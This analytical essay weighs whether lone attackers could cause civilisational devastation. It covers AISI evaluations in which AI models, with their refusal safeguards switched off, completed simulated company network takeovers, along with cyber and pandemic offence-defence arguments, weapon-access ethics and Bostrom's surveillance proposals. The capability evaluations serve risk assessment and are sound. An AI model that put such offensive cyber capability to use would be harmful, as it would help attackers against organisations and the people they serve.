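The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by giving them simulated company networks to break into. One simulation, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged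 22 steps over ten runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in twice as many runs.

AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target. AISI had expected no public model to succeed in 2026, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

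| Simulated network | Model | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

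The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). One person could easily afford either amount.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection software but no human or AI defenders to notice an intrusion and respond. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's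 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The speed of improvement may matter more than any one result. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than both trends. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and also found that each tenfold increase in the computing used during an attack brought a roughly constant gain, with no sign of levelling off.

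A model like this could replace years of training for a lone attacker, leaving the companies' safeguards and the target's defences as the main obstacles. The safeguards may not last long. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reach the same capability during 2027. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can run such models offline, where no company can monitor them.

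### Why there is no single answer for software

The software's owner can use the same kind of model to search for flaws. To judge whether attackers or defenders gain more, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defence and nine that it favours offence. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, he considers how each argument would change as AI advances from its present state to working reliably on its own, then to expert skill, and finally to abilities beyond what people now consider the limits.

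Several of the arguments that seem to conflict apply to different parts of an attack. Attackers need only one success, and they choose the target, the time and the goal. But they must get past every layer of defence on the way to that goal, in a network that the defender designed and can watch. A machine that tries thousands of ways in helps the attacker, while one that checks every login for signs of an intruder helps the defender. The net effect depends on how good each machine is and whether the defender has bought one.

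Lohn also argues that attackers can use less reliable tools than defenders can. A hospital cannot install a security tool that shuts down its computers once a month by mistake, whereas a criminal can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten. Bengio and colleagues likewise observe that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools hinders defenders in critical sectors but not attackers. An advance in AI can therefore be useful to attackers before it is useful to defenders. This advantage should shrink if AI becomes highly reliable.

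Lohn concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer about whether AI will help attackers or defenders. He lists 44 effects and describes his assessments as preliminary. Published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation vary by six orders of magnitude. His analysis lists changes defenders could make, and *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a summary from his own research centre, CSET, stresses that defenders can shift the balance in their favour.

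In a 2025 CNAS report, Caleb Withers finds that AI has so far benefited defenders by letting them respond to new threats on a large scale, but warns that more autonomous models could reverse this. AISI's later results make his warning more credible, though none of its tests set an attacking model against a defending one. An article from the Cato Institute questions whether anyone can measure the balance, because the same operation can be both offensive and defensive. This is a serious difficulty when two states break into each other's networks, but less so when a lone attacker wants to shut down a hospital, since his aim and the hospital's are easy to tell apart.

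### Organisations that are slow to patch

Even if AI gives both sides equally good tools, attackers may gain because many defenders will not use theirs. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that OD-scaling assumes defenders invest. A few large technology companies do, but most firms are what they call "trailing-edge organizations", with old software, few security staff and other priorities. In a British government survey, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

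In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread by itself through hundreds of thousands of computers, locking their files and demanding a ransom. The attackers, whom investigators have linked to North Korea, collected only about $250,000 but caused more than $4bn in losses. The attack used a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for two months earlier. That year intruders also stole records on about 148 million Americans from Equifax, a company that keeps credit histories. They got in through a software flaw that Equifax had learned of in March. The company had patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. The theft began in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended a complete inventory of its computers and automatic patching, and Equifax had done neither.

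Healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official from ARPA-H, the American health research agency that helped DARPA run its competition (Infosecurity Magazine, *#DEFCON*). If a hospital takes more than a year to install a patch, writing it in 45 minutes instead of weeks makes little difference.

A simplified calculation shows how faster tools for everyone can leave defenders worse off. Releasing a patch reveals to attackers that a flaw exists, and 2017 research cited by Murphy and Stone found that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. At that speed, an organisation that installs patches after two weeks is protected before the attack is ready, while one that takes 60 days is exposed for about 39. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day and neither organisation patches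 faster, the first is exposed for 13 days after the release and the second for 59, even if the patch itself was ready weeks sooner.

The slowest organisations are exposed for only slightly longer, with a hospital that takes 491 days to patch going from 470 days of exposure to 490, but they face more attackers. Murphy and Stone argue that most poorly defended firms have escaped because attacking them took skilled labour that was worth more elsewhere. A criminal who expects to make $1,000 on average from attacking a small firm won't do it if the attack takes $3,000 worth of an expert's time, but will if a machine can do it for $168. Murphy and Stone expect firms to respond by spending more on security, though probably only after they have suffered serious damage.

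Their conclusion is a forecast, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. Its effect on the number of attacks was unknown, because better detection could also explain the recorded increase. Many small firms also rent their software from large companies that can patch it for all customers at once. Murphy and Stone accept that customers of Apple and Google benefit from those companies' spending, but note that many firms also run their own software. Haigh now advises organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours. Most British businesses had not committed to fixing flaws even within two weeks, so a large share are unlikely to meet that standard soon.

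In software, then, OD-scaling probably applies to different organisations at different times. A company that uses AI to search all its code and installs every fix immediately may get past the stage at which more effort on both sides helps attackers. An organisation that does not patch stays at that stage, however good the available tools become. No organisation gets past it permanently, because programmers keep adding code, and AI lets them add it faster.

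### Whether damage to software could devastate civilisation

WannaCry was among the most costly cyberattacks on record, but it fell far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is met if world output halves for a decade or about 1.2 billion people die. World output is more than $100tn a year, so halving it for a decade would cost at least $500tn, more than 100,000 times the losses from WannaCry. No cyberattack is known to have killed nearly as many people as an ordinary terrorist bombing.

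People can usually repair damaged software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and delayed operations in hospitals around the world. Nearly all the computers were working again within two weeks. Recovery after a deliberate attack would be harder, because an attacker could destroy the backups and strike again. The accident also showed a drawback of relying on one company to protect millions of computers, since a faulty update can reach them as quickly as a fix.

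To do much more harm, a cyberattack would have to disrupt physical systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that many scholars consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, but that such attacks could in principle lead to disasters in almost every other field. If an attack broke the large transformers in a power grid, replacing them could take more than a year, and a blackout lasting months would cut off water, heating and medical care for millions of people. The number of deaths would depend on the grid's spare parts and how well hospitals coped, as well as on software security.

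It is doubtful that one person could cause this. Power companies use different equipment and settings, so an attacker would have to succeed many times, and engineers can run some machinery by hand. Russia has far greater resources but relied mostly on conventional weapons when it invaded Ukraine. Lohn takes this as some evidence that cyberattacks are less useful than people had believed. AI could make a large attack more feasible for one person by letting them prepare many different attacks at once. A lone attacker might cause enormous economic damage and perhaps thousands of deaths, but seems very unlikely to cause devastation in Bostrom's sense through software alone. Devastation would be more plausible if the attack set off something worse, such as a war between nuclear powers.

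### How contagion separates cost from harm

A bomber who wants to kill twice as many people generally needs a bigger bomb or a second one. Anthrax has a similar limit because it does not normally spread between people. The 2001 outbreak therefore ended when the contaminated letters stopped. With a contagious disease, the attacker has to infect only the first few victims, who infect others without further effort from him.

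Epidemiologists describe contagion by the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2 and each round of infection takes five days, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the 20th round, after 100 days. A 30-day delay in responding allows six more rounds, which multiplies the number of new cases by 64. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but their early growth makes a fast response much more important than in most emergencies.

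The same arithmetic gives defenders against disease an advantage that owners of software lack. They only need to get R below 1, not prevent every infection. If R is 0.5, an attack that initially infects 100 people leads to only about 100 further cases before it dies out. Immunity in just over half the population is enough to stop the growth if R would otherwise be 2, and immunity in just over four-fifths is enough if R would otherwise be 5. A hacker achieves his goal at a company by breaking into its network once, but infecting a few people in a well-protected population achieves very little on the scale that concerns Bostrom.

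### The speed and cost of defence against a pandemic

Most populations have no such protection against a new disease, so they have to build it during the outbreak, after somebody has noticed the disease. The West African Ebola epidemic began in December 2013, but health authorities did not identify the virus until March 2014. The epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people by 2016. Covid-19 was detected sooner. Doctors in Wuhan recognised a cluster of unusual pneumonia in December 2019, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020.

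Vaccine development then went faster than ever before. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design within two days of the genome's publication, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised a different vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, nearly eleven months after the genome appeared. Design took almost none of that time, most of which went on testing whether the vaccines were safe and effective and on making them in quantity. Better AI could therefore make vaccine design much faster and still save only days, unless it also shortened the trials or the manufacturing.

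Vaccines can take months to produce even when the technology is familiar. Manufacturers already knew how to make influenza vaccines when scientists identified a new strain of H1N1 in April 2009, but the first doses were not ready until October, only weeks before the American epidemic reached its second and largest peak.

Vaccines must also reach people, and people must agree to take them. At the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines still prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

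The American government spent about $32bn on developing, making and buying the mRNA vaccines, according to a 2023 study in the *BMJ*. The International Monetary Fund expected the pandemic to cost the world economy more than $12tn by 2024, nearly 400 times as much. The World Health Organization and the World Bank have estimated that preparing adequately for future pandemics would cost the world about $31bn a year. If an attacker could start a comparable pandemic for $1m, the vaccines alone would cost more than 30,000 times as much as the attack. But by Slayton's measure defence would still be an excellent investment, because the losses it could prevent are far larger than its cost.

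Governments can afford these sums, so time is the harder constraint. Many governments and companies aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. After 100 days in the example above, one case would lead to a million new cases per round. If distancing, masks and testing reduced R from 2 to 1.1, there would be only about seven. Even with a fast vaccine, governments therefore need other measures to slow the disease until enough people are vaccinated, and those measures also do harm, such as closed schools and lost work.

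### Whether disease favours attack

Bengio and colleagues mention one study suggesting that offence has the advantage in biosecurity. A single study is weak support for a claim about every disease and every kind of attacker, and several other works that reach the same conclusion rely on argument rather than measurement.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that AI cannot close the gap between attack and defence, for three reasons. Microbes can spread widely before anyone develops and distributes a countermeasure. Repairing life takes a deeper understanding than breaking it, and a medicine, unlike a weapon, must be safe. A defender has to be ready for every disease an attacker might choose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also stresses that countermeasures lag behind agents that copy themselves, and adds that many viruses still have no cure.

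Covid vaccines took far longer to test than to design, which supports the point about time and partly supports the point about safety. The claim that a defender must prepare for everything is weaker. It applies to vaccines that each work against one disease, but soap, masks and clean water work against many. An attacker who wants to cause a pandemic also has to do more than break something, because the agent must spread well among people, and evolution has produced few that spread as well as the virus behind Covid.

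*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that where a technology favours offence, having better AI than the attacker may not be enough to protect a defender. It suggests that even a very capable protein-structure model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. This is plausible because designing a toxic agent and finding a cure differ in difficulty, but nobody has published a direct comparison, and running one would be dangerous.

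These works mostly concern what happens after an attacker has released a dangerous agent. At that stage the attacker's advantage is hard to dispute, at least when the disease spreads fast and has no vaccine. But the offence-defence balance also depends on how hard it is to reach that stage, and the evidence on this favours defence. Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily and failed, and very few of the novices in Hong's trial completed even the core tasks. No private person or group is known to have started a pandemic on purpose. The overall balance for a lone attacker therefore depends on how much money and skill a successful attack takes, which nobody has measured. It would shift sharply towards offence if those requirements fell while vaccines still took most of a year.

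OD-scaling, the way the offence-defence balance shifts as both sides invest more, depends mainly on whether defenders can ever cover every possible attack. Vaccines alone cannot achieve this as long as new diseases keep appearing. The Omicron variant of Covid, which emerged in November 2021, partly escaped the existing vaccines, and American regulators did not authorise updated ones until August 2022. Even if defenders get better at designing medicines as attackers get better at designing biological agents, each new agent would still give the attacker months in which no specific defence exists. More investment on both sides would then help attackers for as long as testing, manufacturing and distribution remained slow.

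Defenders have a better chance of blocking the routes by which diseases reach people, because there are only a few, such as air, water, food, touch and insects. Rich countries that treated their water and sewage almost eliminated cholera and typhoid, without needing to know which strain would arrive next. Bengio and colleagues name reducing the spread of disease indoors as a similar defence against airborne germs. Such a defence works from the first day of an outbreak, and because it only has to bring R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1, it can succeed even if some buildings never adopt it.

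## Whether a person may be kept from destructive means

Clean indoor air protects people without taking anything away from anyone. Societies deal with fire in a similar way. As Nielsen notes, the United States was spending more than $300bn a year on fire safety by 2014, yet shops still sell matches to almost anyone. They can because one fire rarely kills more than a few people and a fire crew can usually put it out. If one person could kill a million people before anyone could respond, a society would also have to decide whether private people may have the means at all. That decision depends partly on costs and skills, but also on what people are entitled to own and how much risk they may impose on one another.

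### The case for access

Liberal societies usually presume that people may do as they like unless someone gives a good reason to stop them. The American philosopher Michael Huemer (2003) builds on this presumption in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* to argue for a prima facie right, one that always carries some weight but can be overridden by strong enough reasons. He argues that owning a gun does not in itself harm anybody. It makes some crimes easier, but the owner would still have to decide to commit one, and states do not normally ban things just because they make crime easier.

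Huemer's main argument concerns self-defence. He imagines a killer breaking into a house where the victim keeps a gun by the bed. An accomplice in the house takes the gun, and the victim dies. Huemer thinks the accomplice has done something close to murder. A government that confiscates guns likewise knows that some people who could have defended themselves will die, although it does not know which ones. Huemer argues that a government may not ban guns unless the ban would prevent many times as many deaths as it caused, just as a judge may not condemn an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill several people.

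A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics proposes a different comparison, in which a third party disarms both the attacker and the victim and then protects the victim. If the police reliably did this, the victim would have much less to complain about. Huemer's *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (2019) defends his argument against the related objection that a ban does not violate the right of self-defence if it makes everyone safer overall. Cetty's *Self-Defense, Claim-Rights, and Guns* offers an explanation of what the accomplice did wrong that does not require a right of self-defence. This unresolved dispute concerns weapons that mostly kill one person at a time.

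Scientists also claim the freedom that research requires, which governments agreed to respect in a 1966 United Nations covenant. The reason is practical as well as moral, because nobody can know in advance which experiment will lead to a vaccine, and an official who forbids one may be wrong. But the freedom to study something does not obviously include the freedom to keep it, just as a historian who studies Cold War missiles has no right to own one.

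The last argument for access is distrust of whoever would hold the monopoly. Governments have killed far more people than private murderers, and purges and famines killed millions under Stalin and millions more under Mao. Secrecy can also protect officials from criticism. Bostrom quotes Howard Morland, who wrote the 1979 magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, as objecting that a few designated experts could declare a topic off limits and so let the nuclear establishment carry on undisturbed. These are good reasons to limit the weapons governments hold, but weak reasons to give everybody else the same ones, because a private hydrogen bomb would threaten its owner's neighbours at least as much as it would threaten any tyrant.

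### Whether a right to a gun extends to a bomb

Libertarians, who want very few limits on what people may own, have considered whether their own arguments would let people own weapons of mass destruction. Freiman, writing on the academic blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, imagines a man called Bobby who keeps a home-made bomb to deter burglars and has a shelter where he would survive the blast. In another version, Bobby defends himself by releasing a deadly airborne disease to which he is immune. According to a reply on the libertarian site Mises Wire, the point is that if people have a right to a means of self-defence, or to any property they acquired legitimately, Bobby could keep an atomic bomb in his garage. Freiman thinks the government may take the weapon away because leaving it with Bobby would expose other people to intolerable risks.

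Huemer can agree, because he accepts that nobody has a right to impose excessive risks on others. He thinks ordinary gun owners pose little risk. When he wrote, about 0.3 in every 100,000 Americans died in gun accidents each year, and 89 per cent of adult murderers in the largest counties already had criminal records. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012) adds that his argument allows regulation short of a ban, such as background checks.

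Huemer's test also rules out private nuclear weapons. In a 1993 survey he cites, Americans reported about 400,000 occasions a year on which they believed a gun had almost certainly saved a life, a figure he thinks is exaggerated. Suppose the figure was correct, nuclear bombs would deter attackers equally well, and each of the country's 77 million gun owners had a bomb instead. If one owner in a million used it each year and killed a million people, 77 million people would die annually, almost 200 times as many as the bombs saved. *Handguns, Philosophers, and the Right to Self-Defense* (2011), which disputes the claim that guns make people safer, notes that even philosophers who defend gun rights would let an enormous social good override those rights.

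Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, reach a similar conclusion without counting lives. In their view, a weapon is legitimate only if its user can confine the harm to the guilty. A pistol or a bazooka passes this test because the user can aim it at an attacker, but a hydrogen bomb in a city does not. Because the result depends on the surroundings, they propose that the limit on how powerful a person's weapons may be should fall as population density rises. If Jupiter had a thousand evenly spaced inhabitants, each could own an atomic bomb, while in a world as crowded as a telephone box even a pistol might be illegal. A contagious disease would fail the test almost anywhere, because its user could not stop the first victims from infecting innocent people.

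A nuclear power station would also harm bystanders if it exploded, as would an aircraft that crashed or a virus that escaped from a laboratory. The Blocks allow all three because they are not weapons. *Property Rights and Gun Control* (2026), a reply to their paper, challenges their comparison with power stations, and the distinction between weapons and other objects is weak for dual-use tools. The September 11 hijackers killed thousands of people with aircraft that were not built as weapons. A virus is equally dangerous whether its owner calls it a weapon or a research sample. A rule based only on an object's purpose would therefore miss the means that a skilled biologist is most likely to have.

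### Risks that nobody agreed to bear

The first argument for limits is that other people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why a society should forbid any harmful act instead of letting people do it and then pay for the damage. One answer is that no payment can make up for some injuries, such as death. Another is that the person may be unable to pay. If a court valued each life at $10m, close to the figure American agencies use, someone who killed a million people would owe $10tn.

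Nozick also works out when having to pay compensation would deter people. A person weighs what he would gain if he escaped against what he would lose if caught, each multiplied by its probability. If the expected gain is larger, compensation alone will probably not deter him, and the state needs a further penalty. No penalty would deter the apocalyptic residual, so the state has to stop them before they attack.

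Fear is Nozick's most distinctive reason for prohibition. Someone who breaks an arm in a fall and collects $2,000 may feel lucky. If a stranger warned the same person that he might come and break their arm next month, and would pay them $2,000 if he did, they would spend the month in dread. Under a system that allowed such acts, millions of people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick concedes that people who grew up with constant danger might stop noticing it, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason for prohibition. Most people have spent their lives within range of nuclear missiles and seldom think about them, which suggests that fear is a poor guide to the size of a risk.

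Owning a bomb creates only a chance of harm, and it is hard to say how small a chance is acceptable. If every risk violated somebody's rights, nobody could drive a car. Nozick considers a rule that would forbid any act whose expected harm, the probability of harm multiplied by its size, is above a fixed limit. By that measure, taking a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is as bad as killing one person for certain. Nozick doubts that theories of natural rights can determine where the limit should be. He also thinks that people may deserve compensation when a society forbids them to do something merely risky, as when it bars an epileptic from driving. A government that closed a harmless virologist's laboratory as a precaution might therefore owe her compensation.

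Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's larger attempt to justify the state fails at every step. If so, it is less clear who may enforce such prohibitions, but it would still be impossible to compensate for a million deaths.

### Access that shrinks as the possible harm grows

These arguments suggest that the more harm someone could do with a thing, the fewer people should have access to it and the stricter the conditions for access should be. The expected number of deaths a year is N × p × H, where N is the number of people with access, p is each person's annual chance of attacking, and H is the number of people each attacker kills. Suppose a society will accept 100 expected deaths a year and p is one in a million. Then 10 million people may have something that can kill ten people, but only 100 may have something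 that can kill a million. For something that can kill a billion, the limit is a tenth of a person, which in practice means nobody.

Vetting can relax these limits. If background checks reduced p to one in ten million, ten times as many people could have access for the same expected harm. Requiring two people to act together helps even more. If each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to misuse their access, the chance that both do is one in a trillion, although a determined attacker might look for a like-minded partner.

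Existing rules mostly follow this pattern:

| Means | Who may have it |
|---|---|
| Kitchen knives | Almost anyone |
| Commercial explosives in the United States | Holders of a federal licence or permit |
| Dangerous pathogens in the United States | Vetted staff at registered institutions |
| Weapons-usable nuclear material in the United States | The government and a few licensed companies, under guard |
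| Live smallpox virus | Two approved laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine governments, and no private person or group |

Lawmakers make exceptions where the danger is small or the need is real. Americans may buy up to 50 pounds of black powder for antique guns without a federal permit. European Union rules keep some ingredients of explosives away from the general public but let farmers and other professional users buy them. There are no private exceptions for the most destructive weapons. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every country to make it illegal for private people and groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

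Bostrom identifies two weaknesses in the rules on pathogens. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so an attacker can look for a laboratory with lax checks. The rules also focus on samples of dangerous germs, although information and technology increasingly matter more.

The principle fits badly with tools that have large everyday benefits. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing himself and 149 other people. The captain could not break in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after September 11 to keep hijackers out. In Nice in 2016 a man killed 86 people with a rented lorry. Airlines still employ hundreds of thousands of pilots, and companies still rent out lorries, because billions of people depend on flights and deliveries. Similarly, since 1957 American law has limited what the owners of a nuclear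 power station must pay after an accident. Lawmakers wanted the electricity, so they accepted a risk that the owners could not fully cover.

A workable principle must therefore weigh benefits as well as the largest possible harm. The benefits of flying can outweigh the deaths of hundreds of people in rare disasters, but it is hard to think of any benefit that would justify a substantial chance of losing civilisation. A society can often provide the benefit without handing over the means. Passengers can fly without learning to pilot an aircraft, and Bostrom suggests that biologists could order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of owning the machines that make it.

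### The High-tech Panopticon

Licences are useless if the means are already everywhere, like the glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's "easy nukes". To prevent attacks, governments would then have to watch what people do. Bostrom imagines a system, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software analyses the encrypted recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can observe them. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other software and human supervisors monitor the officials for abuse.

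Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 a person a year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's 8 billion people, that would be $1.12tn, or roughly 0.9 per cent of a world GDP of around $120tn. When he published the paper in 2019, the share was about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates, and below 1 per cent only after adjusting for price differences between countries. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and it is a large part of average income in the poorest countries, so richer ones would have to pay. Bostrom thinks the system might save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

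He also argues that governments might have to build the system before they know of any specific danger. A laboratory could publish a result in a journal, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone might use it for mass murder. Governments would then have days or even hours to react, but a reliable monitoring system would take years to build.

### The false-alarm problem

Because plotters are so rare, even a very accurate test in the Panopticon could flag many more innocent people than plotters. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, or 8,000 people among 8 billion. A test that flags every plotter and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter.

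This many false alarms might be tolerable if each led only to a telephone call. Imprisoning everyone the test flagged would add 8 million innocent people to the world's roughly 11 million prisoners. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even that ratio would require a test ten times as accurate, which wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000.

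Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse because the software tests each person repeatedly. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each day, and the errors were independent, about 31 per cent of innocent people would be flagged at least once a year. In one version of Bostrom's scheme, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch each suspicious recording and vote on whether to investigate. With 8 million false alarms a day, the average person would have to judge a recording every ten days.

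If a second test also cleared all but one in a thousand of the innocent people it examined, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, only about 8,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, one for each plotter. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, since a chemist whose work is flagged by one test is likely to be flagged by the next. Adding tests can also mean missing more plotters. If each test catches 90 per cent of them, the two in sequence catch 81 per cent and miss 1,520 people, far more than the 240 attackers who could kill 15 per cent of humanity in the world of easy nukes.

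Screening is much easier to manage in a small group. Among 10,000 laboratory workers, the first test would wrongly flag about ten people, and investigators could interview them all within days. The share of alarms that were false would be just as high unless plotters were more common in that group, but far fewer innocent people would suffer, and all of them would have accepted screening as part of the job. Screening also works better when preparations for an attack look unusual. Few people have any reason to order a dangerous pathogen, but everybody handles glass and batteries. Screening therefore works best for the means that licences can already control, and worst for weapons made from everyday materials, the situation for which Bostrom designed the Panopticon.

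### Who would control the monitors

Bostrom acknowledges that even a perfectly accurate system would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on people who now rely on anonymity. People who believed everything they did was recorded might become more timid and conventional. A system kept switched off until an emergency, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", would still be dangerous. He quotes Sanchez's 2013 warning that officials might use compulsory home cameras lawfully for years, but that the cameras would be "too potent a tool of control" if panicked or malicious people took charge.

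He also argues that if one attack could kill billions of people, it would be unacceptable for even a single country to leave its citizens unmonitored. He compares a country that refused to monitor them, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. A world authority strong enough to overrule that country would be a single point of failure. If a permanent tyranny took it over, the victims could not flee abroad, as victims of tyranny sometimes can now, and there would be no freer countries to show that there is an alternative. Small risks of this accumulate, as they do with weapons, and if the chance of such a takeover were 1 per cent a year, it would probably happen within 70 years.

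Bostrom answers that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He says the argument for surveillance grows stronger roughly in proportion to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Nobody can estimate that probability well, but people would begin to lose their privacy as soon as the system started.

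Nielsen hopes for monitoring that also constrains the monitors. Bostrom describes one way to attempt this, called structured transparency. Anyone using the system would first need permission from several independent bodies, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Many airport scanners limit information in this way on a small scale. Software examines the scan and shows the guard a generic outline of a body, marked wherever a search is needed. Encryption could prevent anyone from opening a recording without the consent of three courts, but it would not help if one ruler had appointed all the judges. Bostrom adds that even if the system remained uncorrupted, others might copy it without its safeguards.

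In practice he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for some laboratory staff, better tracking of important materials and equipment, and stronger systems for whistleblowers. These would protect against only some of the dangers, but if they did more harm than good, a government could abandon them much more easily than universal surveillance.

### People who already have the power

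Keeping private people away from nuclear weapons leaves the weapons with officials. The American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Sotos counted only the leaders of the United States and Russia as able to end civilisation in this way, but the number may have been larger. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, as claiming that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch extended several levels down the chain of command. Still more officers could physically launch without that authority. During the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike.

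On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the exhausted captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when the warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

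Nielsen credits Petrov and Arkhipov each with choosing to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange, but this can't be established for either man. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. The account of Arkhipov's actions depends largely on memories that others recorded decades later. Still, each held a post in which one person's mistake could have contributed to millions of deaths.

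Petrov later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new warning system. His judgement was consistent with the false-alarm calculation, because surprise nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a fairly reliable system will be false.

The United States requires two officers to carry out a nuclear missile launch, which reduces dependence on one person's judgement, but the president alone can still order the launch. If nobody should have sole control of something that could kill a billion people, that applies to presidents as well as to private citizens. Defenders of sole authority reply that a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack, and that an enemy who expected hesitation might be more willing to strike. These arguments justify, at most, sole authority to respond to an attack already under way,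 but the president can also order a first strike alone.

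## Building defences before the means spread

Licences and launch rules limit who can use a dangerous technology. A society can also prepare for those limits to fail by building defences against the technology before it spreads. If most buildings filtered their air, an airborne disease would do less damage, however many people were able to release one.

### Why the order of inventions matters

Bostrom first stated the principle of differential technological development in 2002. He argued that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the defence comes first. Against determinism, he argued that the order matters even if every possible technology will eventually arrive. Where the defence cannot come first, he wants the gap to be short, so that people can get through it with other measures or luck.

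Suppose a weapon creates a 5 per cent risk of devastation each year until there is a defence. The total risk is about 40 per cent if the defence arrives ten years after the weapon, and about 19 per cent if it arrives four years after. A government could shorten the gap by delaying the weapon or speeding up the defence. Delaying the weapon requires every laboratory that might develop it to hold back, whereas one laboratory can develop a vaccine for everybody.

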